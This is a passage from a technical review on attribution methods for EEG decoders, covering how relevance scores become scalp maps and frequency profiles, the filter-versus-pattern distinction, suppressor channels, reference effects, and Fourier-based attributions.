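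Later studies applied the same method to other decoders. *Mutual Information-driven Subject-invariant and Class-relevant Deep Representation Learning in BCI* (2019) applied the $\varepsilon$-rule to EEGNet and Deep ConvNet and compared the relevance maps with maps of spectral power. Both kinds of map highlighted motor areas opposite the imagined hand, including for people whose data were not used to train the network. Bang and Lee (2021), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Subject-Independent Motor Imagery Classification*, also used LRP on a decoder for new users. They were concerned that without an explanation nobody could tell whether high accuracy came from neurophysiology or from noise.

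By 2026 the decoders were transformers with millions of parameters. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues applied AttnLRP to LaBraM, with the $\gamma$-rule in the convolutional layers that turn patches into tokens and the $w^2$-rule at the input, where voltages have no fixed bounds. Like Sturm and colleagues ten years earlier, they summed the scores over time to get a score for each electrode, and again found signs of eye movements in motor imagery. Their maps show scores by electrode and time but not by frequency, and they leave translating the scores into frequencies to future work.

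## Spatial attributions: from electrode scores to scalp maps

For 100 trials of the one-second EEGNet segment, an attribution method returns 819,200 scores. The usual scalp map reduces these to 64 numbers, one per electrode, by summing over time and averaging over trials, then interpolates colours between the electrodes. Each step removes or adds something, and a reader cannot tell what from the finished map. Careful plotting also does not solve the harder problem of suppressor channels.

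### From an array of scores to a coloured head

Ma and Wang average each channel's scores over the time samples and plot the result at the electrode's position on the head. Summing the scores instead changes the map only by a constant factor. Neither map shows when an electrode mattered. In Trocellier and colleagues' motor imagery study, a map summed over the whole trial would have kept the parietal peak but lost the early timing that links it to the arrow cue.

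Averaging scores over trials hides differences between trials. Suppose a decoder relies only on C3 in half of the trials and only on O1 in the other half, with a score of 1 each time. The average gives 0.5 to each electrode, the same as for a decoder that gives both a score of 0.5 in every trial. In the class-averaged maps of Širca and colleagues, EEGNet, LaBraM and NeuroRVQ showed relevance over parietal as well as central electrodes on a motor imagery data set. These maps do not show whether the decoders combine the two regions or use central activity for some people and parietal activity for others, which would matter when deciding whether a decoder suits a new user. If every trial is scaled before averaging, a trial with tiny scores also counts as much as one with large scores.

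Plotting programs fill the space between electrodes by interpolating from the nearest ones, linearly or with smooth curves. This is reasonable for voltages because the skull blurs the field of every source before it reaches the scalp, but attribution scores need not vary smoothly. A decoder that subtracts one electrode's signal from its neighbour's may give the two electrodes scores of −2 and +2, and the map then fades through zero between them, where there is no electrode.

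### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues separate two questions that a coloured head runs together: how a decoder combines the electrodes to get its output, and at which electrodes the extracted signal is present. For a linear decoder, the weights $w$ answer the first question. They form the filter, and the output is

$$\hat s = w^\top x .$$

The second question needs a model in the opposite direction, which describes the recording in terms of the output:

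$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon .$$

The vector $a$ is the pattern. Each of its entries gives the strength and sign with which the extracted signal appears at one electrode. If the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the output, there is exactly one pattern for each filter,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat s}^2},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the electrodes and $\sigma_{\hat s}^2$ the variance of the output. For a decoder with several outputs the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$. The product $\Sigma_x w$ is just the covariance of each electrode with the output, so anyone who has the recordings and the decoder's outputs can compute it.

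In the heartbeat example, the output equals the signal, so electrode 1 covaries with it and electrode 2 does not. The filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0). Filters and patterns agree in general only if the electrodes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which volume conduction prevents in EEG.

Haufe and colleagues measured the difference in a simulation with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal of interest appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. Over 100 data sets, the filters of three linear classifiers correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns computed from them reached at least 0.96. The filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where the signal of interest was absent. These weights were so consistent across the data sets that they would have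 passed a significance test. An attribution map that looks the same after every training run may therefore show the signal in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues extracted five alpha rhythms from five minutes of real EEG, recorded while a person rested with closed eyes. All five filters had their largest weights over central electrodes, although three of the rhythms came from the back of the head. This matters for motor imagery, because a reader of the filters could easily mistake the visual alpha rhythm for the motor one. The patterns were smooth, and a single source in the brain fitted each one with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. The filters' values changed abruptly between neighbouring electrodes, so the same fit reached only 0.27 to 0.56. Interpolating between electrodes is therefore defensible for patterns but adds little information for filters.

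A filter can also give a low weight to an electrode that carries the signal. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes this problem in functional MRI. When two voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) carry nearly the same information, the fitting procedure may give weight to only one. The same can happen with neighbouring electrodes, so a low weight at C3 does not show that C3 lacks the signal. Simplifying the decoder does not solve this because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a filter with few non-zero weights may still extract a source that reaches many electrodes.

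This carries over to attribution because the gradient of a linear decoder is its filter. *Spontaneous Spatial Cognition Emerges during Egocentric Video Viewing through Non-invasive BCI* (2025) decoded spatial position and orientation from the EEG of people watching first-person video. It computed the gradient of a loss with respect to the voltages, found that the scores for position were concentrated near central electrodes, and interpreted this as suggesting that midline sensorimotor or parietal regions were involved. The gradient does not support that inference, because central weights can extract occipital activity, as the resting EEG shows, and a deeper network could do the same.

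Patterns also have limits. For a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each electrode and the class label, which can be computed without a decoder. It therefore shows where the classes differ but almost nothing about what the decoder does. A pattern also highlights electrodes that record some other process if that process accompanies the task, as the button presses do in the P300 experiment. Its accuracy also depends on the decoder, because noise left in the decoder's output leaks into the pattern.

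### A suppressor channel worked through

The heartbeat example is extreme because the second electrode removes the noise perfectly. Wilming and colleagues analysed a more realistic version. Let the class be $z = \pm 1$ with equal probability, and let two channels record

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2 ,$$

where the noise terms have variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and a correlation of $c = 0.8$. Channel 2 is independent of the class. Its noise predicts part of the noise in channel 1, however, and the best use of it is to subtract $k\,x_2$ with

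$$k = \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2} = 1.012 .$$

This lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to $s_1^2(1 - c^2) = 0.288$. The best possible accuracy rises from 86.8% with channel 1 alone to 96.9% with both. Scaled to length 1, the optimal weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so channel 2, which has no class information, gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude than channel 1, which has all of it.

| Quantity | Channel 1 (informative) | Channel 2 (suppressor) |
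|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 86.8% | 50% |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Mean absolute value of gradient × input | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Signed mean of gradient × input, trials with $z = +1$ | 0.70 | 0 |
| Credit from pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern, unscaled ($\Sigma_x w$) | 0.91 | 0 |

The covariance of channel 2 with the output is $0.703 \times 0.506 - 0.711 \times 0.5 = 0$, which gives the zero in the last row. For channel 1, the formula published by Wilming and colleagues gives 0.20 instead of 0.91 because it includes only the noise covariance and omits the variance of the class signal. Both versions give zero for channel 2.

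Pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness, removes a feature and measures how much worse the decoder gets. Measured by the mean squared difference between output and class, the full decoder's error is 0.231. It rises to 0.484 without channel 2 and to 1.253 without channel 1. These increases, 0.25 and 1.02, are the credits in the table. The test ranks the channels sensibly here, but it also credits channel 2, the suppressor, so it cannot show when a channel highlighted in an attribution map has no class information. Ranking channels by their weights is not reliable either, because in other examples the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative channel.

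The two rows for gradient × input show how much the scores depend on the order of averaging and taking absolute values. For a linear decoder without a constant term, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP with zero baselines all give the same scores as gradient × input. Within one class, channel 2, the suppressor, is positive as often as negative, so its signed scores cancel over trials. If absolute values are taken first, as Širca and colleagues do, it keeps about half the strength of the informative channel. Averaging signed scores helps with evoked potentials, where the classes differ in their mean voltage, but fails in motor imagery, where every electrode averages to about zero in both classes and the decoder has to use power.

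Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many other methods for this decoder, and most of them give channel 2 a nonzero score. SHAP does so whether or not the values filled in for missing features respect the correlation between the channels. The pattern and three other methods give it a score of zero, and all four use the distribution of the data as well as the decoder. A decoder with weights of 0.70 at C3 and −0.71 at C4 might be comparing two informative hemispheres, or it might be using C4 to remove noise from C3. Because the weights are the same in both cases, a method that uses only the decoder cannot distinguish them.

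### Error or accurate report

Whether the score on channel 2 is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that people often take a high score as a sign that the feature is related to the target, although the feature may only influence the model. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows a patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose better. A clinician who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

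This argument is right when a scalp map is read as brain physiology. More trials would make a peak over a suppressor channel more stable, but would not remove it.

An engineer who maintains the decoder needs to see that same peak. If channel 2 fails and delivers zeros, accuracy drops from 96.9% to 86.8%. The decoder also depends on the correlation between the two noise terms. If that correlation vanished in a new session, perhaps because someone refitted the cap, the old weights would add the noise of channel 2 instead of removing noise, and accuracy would fall to 80.9%, lower than with channel 1 alone. A map that left channel 2 blank would hide this weakness. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows that such dependence is normal, because in a linear model with a structured distractor, the distractor mainly determines the direction of the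 weights, and that direction has to change whenever the distractor does.

The score on channel 2 is therefore a false positive only under the physiological reading. Under the other reading, a method that gave channel 2 a score of zero would be unfaithful to the model.

The two readings conflict most often at the forehead electrodes. A high score there can mean that the decoder uses eye movements to tell left from right, in which case its accuracy is partly an artefact. It can also mean that the decoder uses the forehead signal to subtract blinks from the central channels, which is good signal processing. Attribution methods do not separate these cases, as Wilming and colleagues note for suppressors and confounders in general, but comparing the recorded forehead signal between classes can. If the signal differs, the decoder could use that difference to classify. If neither its mean nor its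 power differs, noise cancellation is the more likely explanation.

### Patterns for non-linear decoders

Haufe and colleagues' formula does not apply to deep decoders, because they are nonlinear. Kindermans and colleagues extended it to networks of rectified linear units by computing a pattern for every unit instead of one for the whole network. They split a unit's input into a signal, which varies with the unit's output, and a distractor, which does not. A good estimate of the signal leaves a remainder with no linear information about the output. For a linear unit, this criterion gives Haufe and colleagues' pattern, $a = \mathrm{Cov}[x, y]/\sigma_y^2$. A rectified unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, so its weights only have to cancel distractors that occur when the sum is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern, $a_+$, from the inputs that activate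 the unit and another from the rest.

PatternNet replaces the weights with $a_+$ in the usual backward pass and returns an estimate of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution replaces them with the products $w \odot a_+$ and returns contributions to the output. In the two-channel example, the product for channel 2 is zero.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier. In its higher layers, the weights were hardly better than random directions at capturing what a unit responded to, which suggests that deep networks use much of their capacity to cancel distractors. They also replaced patches of an image with their mean colour, in the order of their scores. The classifier's confidence fell fastest when the scores came from the two-part estimator. The plain linear pattern, applied layer by layer, did worse than gradient × input, so the linear formula does not carry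 over to deep networks without the adjustment. The derivation covers only linear layers, rectified units, max-pooling and a final softmax. EEGNet's ELU outputs compressed negative values, and the weights in attention layers change with every input, so both would need new rules.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, avoid the inside of the network altogether. They note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on non-linear test problems with suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from an ordinary explanation of one input and corrects it with the training data:

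1. Describe the input by a smaller set of features $x'$, such as patches of an image.
2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around this input, as LIME and KernelSHAP do. Its weights $w$ are a local filter.
3. Apply the linear model to the training examples, which gives $\tilde y = w^\top x'$, and give more importance to examples near the input through a weighting function $\Pi$.
4. Compute the pattern from these weighted examples:

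$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[x', \tilde y]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde y] + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when there are few neighbours. The formula uses the output of the linear model and not the true class, because the true class would explain the task instead of the network.

Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three channels, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and a class given by the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best decoder computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is rarely zero, but the pattern of $x_3$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is always zero. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, PatternLocal gave $x_3$ almost no importance, whereas LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave it substantial importance.

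Gjølbye and colleagues state the derivation for any weighting function that depends only on distance, but they insert the covariances of the whole data set, so it is less general than it looks. Within a very small neighbourhood, the features are nearly uncorrelated and have equal variance, so pattern and filter nearly coincide. PatternLocal then essentially returns the local weights, including the one on the suppressor. With a wide neighbourhood, PatternLocal removes the suppressor but no longer describes the decoder around one trial.

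Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal mainly on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 artificial images of 64 × 64 pixels that show small block shapes in noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlate, which turns background pixels into suppressors. They compared PatternLocal with established attribution methods and two simple edge detectors. Because the locations of the shapes were known, they could tune every method to match them, using separate images. PatternLocal was clearly best when the class depended on the combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated in uncorrelated noise. For moving shapes in correlated noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was level with or worse than the edge detectors, which do not use the network. On brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed, and PatternLocal fitted the lesions better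 than LIME in the published examples.

All of these tests used images. The method assumes that features line up across examples, and EEG electrodes do, because each is in roughly the same place in every trial. Time samples do not line up in motor imagery, where the phase of the mu rhythm is random, so the covariance between a voltage and the output averages out. One would have to use band power as the feature instead, and Haufe and colleagues caution that linear models of such non-linear features cannot recover the underlying sources. Real recordings also have no known answer against which to tune the neighbourhood, but simulated EEG does.

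### What the reference does to a map

Each channel is the voltage difference between an electrode and the reference, so filters and patterns both depend on the reference. For example, a decoder might compute the potential at C3 minus the potential at C4. With a Cz reference, the decoder needs a weight of +1 at C3 and −1 at C4, and a gradient map shows both hemispheres. With a C4 reference, the C3 channel already contains the difference and the C4 channel is flat. A single weight at C3 then gives the same output for the same brain activity, and the map shows one hemisphere.

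The common average reference causes a subtler problem because it makes the channels sum to zero at every instant, so adding the same constant to all weights doesn't change the output. The weights (1, −1, 0, 0, …) and (2, 0, 1, 1, …) are the same decoder on such data, but they produce different maps, and which one appears depends on the training run. The gradient of a deep decoder has the same ambiguity at each time sample. Subtracting the mean gradient over all electrodes at each sample removes it and gives the gradient with respect to the potentials before re-referencing.

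Patterns change more simply, because re-referencing to electrode $r$ subtracts that electrode's value from the whole pattern, giving $a_i - a_r$. In the two-channel example, the pattern is (0.91, 0). It becomes (0, −0.91) with channel 1 as the reference and (0.45, −0.45) with the average of the two channels. The zero on the suppressor channel therefore holds only for the reference that Wilming and colleagues used. A pattern shows where the signal is relative to a reference, as does a class comparison at each electrode.

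Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding*, measured how the choice of reference affects a decoder's decisions. They presented every test trial from three data sets of left- and right-hand imagery to the same trained EEGNet under six references. All six preserved the information about differences between electrodes, yet two references led to different classes in 25%, 27% and 17% of cases in the three data sets. Converting every version to the common average before decoding eliminated the disagreement for every person and all four decoders. For data with a single reference electrode, the conversion subtracts the mean of all channels, with the reference included as a channel of zeros.

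Zhou and colleagues tested predictions and did not compute attribution maps. But for methods whose scores sum to the output, a change in the decision means that the scores, and therefore the maps, also changed. Converting between references also requires all the electrodes. When half of the 64 electrodes were removed, accuracy depended on which 32 remained, and no change of reference can recover what the missing electrodes recorded. A common average over 64 electrodes is a different reference from one over 22, so scalp maps from two laboratories that both report a common average may differ for that reason alone.

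## Spectral attributions: from time samples to frequency bands

The input has no frequency axis to sum along, so researchers have to construct frequency scores to tell whether a decoder relies on the mu or the beta rhythm. They do this in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

The common tool is the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a segment of $N$ samples as a sum of waves,

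$$x_n = \sum_{k=0}^{N/2} a_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\Big).$$

Here $a_k$ is the amplitude of wave $k$ and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. The wave's power is proportional to $a_k^2$. The spacing between frequencies, in Hz, is one divided by the segment's length in seconds, so the one-second EEGNet segment has waves at 0, 1, 2, ..., 64 Hz.

A decoder with one electrode shows how the methods differ. Suppose the signal contains a 2 Hz wave of amplitude 4, a 10 Hz wave of amplitude 2 and a 20 Hz wave of amplitude 1, all starting at their peaks. The amplitudes fall with frequency, as they do in EEG. The decoder removes everything below 5 Hz, squares what remains and takes the mean. A wave of amplitude $a$ has a mean square of $a^2/2$, so the 10 Hz wave contributes 2, the 20 Hz wave contributes 0.5 and the 2 Hz wave contributes nothing, giving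 an output of 2.5.

### The spectrum of an attribution map

The quickest method is to compute an ordinary attribution map and take its Fourier transform. This works fairly well with the plain gradient. The gradient of the example decoder is proportional to the filtered signal, so its spectrum has peaks at 10 and 20 Hz and nothing at 2 Hz. The peaks have a ratio of 2:1, like the amplitudes, although the contributions have a ratio of 4:1. In motor imagery, the phase of the rhythm varies randomly between trials, and so does the phase of the gradient, so one has to transform each trial separately and then average the magnitudes.

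The method fails when the map already contains the voltage as a factor, as gradient × input does. The product of two waves consists of waves at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

$$\cos A \cos B = \tfrac12\cos(A+B) + \tfrac12\cos(A-B).$$

Multiplying a 10 Hz gradient by a 10 Hz voltage gives a constant and a 20 Hz wave. Multiplying the same gradient by the 2 Hz voltage gives waves at 8 and 12 Hz. In the example, the 8 and 12 Hz waves are the largest peaks in the map's spectrum, though the signal contains neither frequency. Integrated Gradients and most forms of LRP also multiply the voltage by some factor, so their maps have the same defect.

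Gradients can also contain frequencies introduced by the network's own layers. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), a paper on image networks, reports that earlier work on a method called FORGrad traced high-frequency noise in gradient maps mainly to max-pooling and to striding, where a layer skips positions. EEGNet's first pooling step averages blocks of four samples at 128 Hz, which could similarly leave a 32 Hz pattern in the gradient, just above the beta band.

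### Why absolute values double the frequency

Many analysts take the absolute value of a map before doing anything else. For a scalp map that is a debatable choice, but for a spectrum it is an error. Let the map be a pure 10 Hz wave, $\sin\theta$ with $\theta = 2\pi \cdot 10\,t$. Shifting a 10 Hz wave by half a cycle reverses its sign, whereas $|\sin\theta|$ stays the same under that shift. The absolute value therefore cannot contain any 10 Hz component. It has a mean of

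$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \sin\theta \, d\theta = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64,$$

and its component at twice the frequency has the coefficient

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \sin\theta \cos 2\theta \, d\theta = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} (\sin 3\theta - \sin\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\frac23 - 2\Big) = -\frac{4}{3\pi} \approx -0.42.$$

The full series is

$$|\sin\theta| = \frac{2}{\pi} - \frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\frac{\cos 2\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 4\theta}{15} + \frac{\cos 6\theta}{35} + \dots\Big),$$

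with amplitudes of 0.42 at 20 Hz, 0.08 at 40 Hz and 0.04 at 60 Hz. Squaring the map, as some smoothed gradient methods do, has a similar effect, since $\sin^2\theta = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos 2\theta$.

In motor imagery, the error is hard to notice because the wrong answer is plausible. Doubling moves the mu band (8–13 Hz) to 16–26 Hz, inside the beta band, so a decoder that uses only the mu rhythm would appear to use beta, which is also a motor rhythm. If the 10 Hz wave in the map grows and fades over a second or so, the constant term follows it and also appears in the spectrum, as slow activity of a few hertz or less.

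In *AIM*, a paper on testing attribution maps, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) demonstrated the effect on a 10 Hz example, where the absolute value of the gradient had its dominant component near 20 Hz. They then used SSVEP recordings to check whether it matters on real EEG. Their test normally replaces the frequencies that a map marks as important and measures how much the decoder's accuracy falls. In the corrected version, they instead replaced the components at half of each marked frequency. This improved the faithfulness scores of several unsigned methods, including the absolute values of the gradient, of gradient × input and of Integrated Gradients. They give no figures for the gains. They call the correction a diagnostic because real EEG contains harmonics and non-linear mixing.

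Harmonics also weaken the evidence. If a map correctly marks the 24 Hz harmonic of a 12 Hz flicker, halving moves the test to 12 Hz, where the decoder may well have its strongest evidence, and the score could improve without any doubling in the map. Halving the frequencies of signed maps too, which should worsen their scores, would help separate the two explanations. In practice, keeping the signs until after the Fourier transform and only then taking magnitudes avoids the doubling, except for gradient × input, whose signed map already doubles frequencies.

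### A Fourier layer in front of the decoder

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) changes the network's input instead of the finished attribution map. It transforms the trial into Fourier coefficients and adds a layer before the network that turns them back into voltages. The combined network gives the same output as the original without retraining, but its inputs are Fourier coefficients, so an attribution method can score frequencies directly.

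For LRP the extra layer needs only one further step. If $R_n$ is the relevance of sample $n$, each wave receives a share of it in proportion to what the wave contributed to the voltage at that sample:

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{a_k\cos(2\pi kn/N + \varphi_k)}{x_n}\, R_n .$$

(The published formula has a minus sign before $\varphi_k$, which does not follow from the paper's definition of the phase.) The waves add up to the voltage, so the scores over frequencies have the same total as the scores over time. With gradient × input, $R_n/x_n$ is the gradient, and $R_k$ is wave $k$ multiplied by the gradient and summed over time.

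| Quantity in the example | 2 Hz | 8 Hz | 10 Hz | 12 Hz | 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of the signal | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| True contribution to the output | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spectrum of the gradient map (× number of samples) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Spectrum of the gradient × input map (× number of samples) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourier layer with gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
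| Fourier layer with Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Fourier layer removes the false peaks at 8 and 12 Hz. Gradient × input still overstates every contribution by a factor of two, while Integrated Gradients gives the exact values.

The score measures different things in different decoders. It is the product of a wave's amplitude, the gradient's amplitude at the same frequency, and the cosine of the phase difference between the two. In a decoder that relies on band power, the gradient has the same phase as the signal, so the cosine is 1 and the score reflects power. In a decoder that matches a fixed waveform, such as a P300, waves of the same amplitude can have positive, zero or negative scores depending on their phase.

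Dividing by $x_n$ causes no problems if the relevance of each sample is the voltage times a finite factor, as with the $\varepsilon$- and $\gamma$-rules. The $w^2$-rule, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used at the input of LaBraM, does not have this form, so the quotient becomes very large wherever the signal crosses zero. Their maps would need a different rule in the first layer before they could be converted to frequencies this way.

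Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals of 2,560 samples, each a mixture of sine waves. A small network identified which of four target frequencies each signal contained, with more than 99% accuracy. On the target frequencies fell 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave the same results, as expected for a nearly linear network, while the plain gradient reached only 51% and 46%. Cutting the signal into windows to see how relevance changed over time made the attributions less accurate. In the low-noise task, 36% of the relevance fell on the right frequencies with windows a tenth of the signal's length, and 80% with windows half its length.

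The loss comes from leakage. A Fourier transform of a short segment spreads any wave that doesn't complete a whole number of cycles over neighbouring frequencies. In a one-second EEG segment, a 12.5 Hz rhythm appears at 12 and 13 Hz with about 64% of its amplitude each, and the remainder spreads further out. About half of its power therefore falls at 13 Hz or above and counts toward the beta score if the beta band starts at 13 Hz. Windows with tapered ends reduce the distant leakage but widen the peak.

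The ECG example in the same paper is the best argument for the extra step. A heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy seemed to rely on the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. In the frequency domain, the largest score fell on 0 Hz, the mean of the signal, in 44.3% of test samples. The map over time could not show this because a constant offset contributes a little to every sample. EEG preprocessing usually removes the mean, but a time map can obscure slow drifts in the same way. Vielhaben and colleagues did not test EEG. Their method treats each channel separately, so it cannot show interactions between electrodes.

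### Later versions of the Fourier layer

*Explanation Space* (2024) argues that the special LRP rule is unnecessary, because any attribution method will run on the network with the inverse Fourier transform attached. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) used this approach to show why a frequency map can contain information that no transform of the time map recovers. It trained a network on artificial series with a short characteristic shape, a dominant frequency, or both. For the same series and network, DeepLIFT over time highlighted the shape, and DeepLIFT over frequencies highlighted the dominant frequency. The rhythm's importance was spread thinly over all the time samples, while the shape's importance fell on a few. An EEG trial with both an evoked potential and a rhythm, such as a P300 with a button press, presents the same situation.

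They also proposed a way to detect such cases. If a sequence of $N$ values has $N_t$ non-zero entries, its Fourier transform has $N_f$ with

$$N_t N_f \ge N .$$

If a time map of the 128-sample segment is concentrated on 8 samples and the frequency map on 4 of the 128 Fourier coefficients, the product is 32. This is below 128, so the two maps cannot be transforms of each other. Real maps have few exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues used a version of the theorem that tolerates small values. Their test gave inconsistent results. Among series of one class that contained both features, it flagged 76% of the DeepLIFT maps for one network and none for another. With LIME, it flagged between 78% and 100% of the maps, including those for series with only one feature. A violation shows that the two maps are not counterparts, but the cause may be a noisy attribution method rather than a second feature.

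Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extended Integrated Gradients to Fourier coefficients, which are complex numbers that hold both amplitude and phase. The method attributes the output to the real and the imaginary part of each coefficient and adds the two, which preserves completeness. For a network with one filter, a rectified linear unit and an average, they derived the score exactly. A single wave of amplitude $a$ at a frequency where the filter's gain is $b$ receives

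$$\frac{ab}{\pi},$$

and every other frequency receives zero. This score grows with amplitude. In the example decoder, which squares, it grows with power. Two decoders that use the same rhythm can therefore produce different profiles merely because their non-linear functions differ.

In a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, deleting the 3% of Fourier coefficients with the highest attribution scores changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of time samples. This comparison favours frequencies because a few coefficients can hold most of a nearly periodic pulse, while 3% of the time samples cannot. In their EEG case study, Kechris and colleagues attributed a seizure detector's output to independent components, not to frequencies.

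### Random changes to the amplitudes

The oldest of these methods for deep EEG decoders needs no access to gradients. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, proceeded as follows:

1. Transform every training trial into amplitudes and phases.
2. Add random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to all amplitudes and keep the phases.
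3. Transform the result back into voltages and record how the class scores before the softmax change.
4. Repeat this 400 times and correlate the noise at each electrode and frequency with the change in each class score.

They checked that the changes were small. Accuracy on the altered trials stayed above 99.5% of its original level.

Because the changes are small, one can work out what the correlation measures. If $\beta_k$ is the slope of the output with respect to the amplitude at frequency $k$, the output changes by about $\sum_j \beta_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise. With equal noise everywhere, the correlation for frequency $k$ is

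$$\frac{\beta_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \beta_j^2}} .$$

The map is therefore a rescaled gradient with respect to amplitude. In the example decoder, the slopes are 2 at 10 Hz and 1 at 20 Hz. Like any gradient, the map shows how sensitive the output is to each frequency's amplitude, not how much that frequency contributes to the output.

This matters because the EEG background spectrum falls roughly as $1/f$, so noise of a fixed size is a small relative change at 5 Hz and a large one at 80 Hz. Where the noise exceeds the amplitude, the sum can become negative, which reverses the wave's phase, so the phases do not strictly stay fixed. Scaling the noise to the amplitude at each frequency would give a measure closer to contribution.

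The frequency profile of a deep network trained on hand and foot movements had peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues found similar peaks in the accuracy of a conventional classifier trained on one band at a time, so the peaks do not come from the method alone. Muscle artefacts are still a reason for caution about the gamma peak, as *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns.

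They also caution that the accompanying scalp maps do not necessarily show where alpha is higher during a movement. Raising alpha amplitude over the right side of the head raised the class score for the right hand, but the network may use those electrodes as suppressor channels.

Because the method leaves the phases (almost) unchanged, it largely misses a decoder's reliance on a waveform. *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals* (2017) decoded whether people were watching a robot succeed or fail, and used both amplitude changes and direct voltage changes. It concentrated on the voltage maps because a conventional classifier based on the time course outperformed one based on band power, which performed at chance in one experiment.

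### Removing a band

Band ablation applies occlusion to frequencies by removing band $b$ from the trial and taking the difference $f(X) - f(X_{\text{without } b})$. In the example, the difference is 2 for a band around 10 Hz and 0.5 for one around 20 Hz. *FreqRISE* (2024) repeatedly removes a random combination of frequencies and transforms the result back into voltages. It then scores each frequency by the decoder's outputs for the signals that kept it.

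Ma and Wang combine ablation with Integrated Gradients. For each electrode and each of five bands, they apply a band-stop filter to that electrode alone, use the filtered trial as the baseline, and sum the scores over time. The calculation is more elaborate than it needs to be. Only one electrode differs between the baseline and the trial, so by completeness the sum is exactly

$$f(X) - f(X_{\text{without band } b \text{ at electrode } c}),$$

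which takes two forward passes and no gradients. The score therefore shares occlusion's weakness with redundant electrodes, and removing the alpha rhythm from O1 alone may change little if the decoder can find it at O2. In their experiments Ma and Wang describe the analysis differently, as Integrated Gradients on band-power features, for which this identity need not hold. They tested their electrode and time rankings by masking but report no such test for the bands.

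The filter is another source of error. A common filter design needs about 3.3 seconds of signal for a 1 Hz transition between passing and blocking, but the EEGNet segment lasts one second. A shorter filter also removes part of the neighbouring bands and distorts the signal near the ends of the segment. Setting Fourier coefficients to zero gives sharp band edges but treats the segment as if it repeated endlessly. The jump from its last sample to its first then spreads over all frequencies, and deleting some of them leaves ripples at both ends. Filtering the continuous recording before cutting it into trials avoids most of these errors.

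Two further problems come from the EEG itself:

- **Harmonics.** Like flicker responses, the mu rhythm has harmonics, because its arch shape gives it a component near 20 Hz as well as the one near 10 Hz. If the decoder can use either component, removing one band at a time makes both look unimportant. If it uses only the 20 Hz component, the score is correct for the decoder but says little about a separate beta rhythm.
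- **The background spectrum.** A band-stop filter removes the rhythm together with the $1/f$ background and leaves a gap that no real EEG has. Low bands also lose more amplitude than high ones, and wide bands more than narrow ones. For comparison with their own method, Hsieh and colleagues used a gentler replacement that fits a smooth curve in $1/f$ to the rest of the spectrum, fills the band with it and keeps the phases. This removes a peak above the background but can leave an evoked waveform partly intact.

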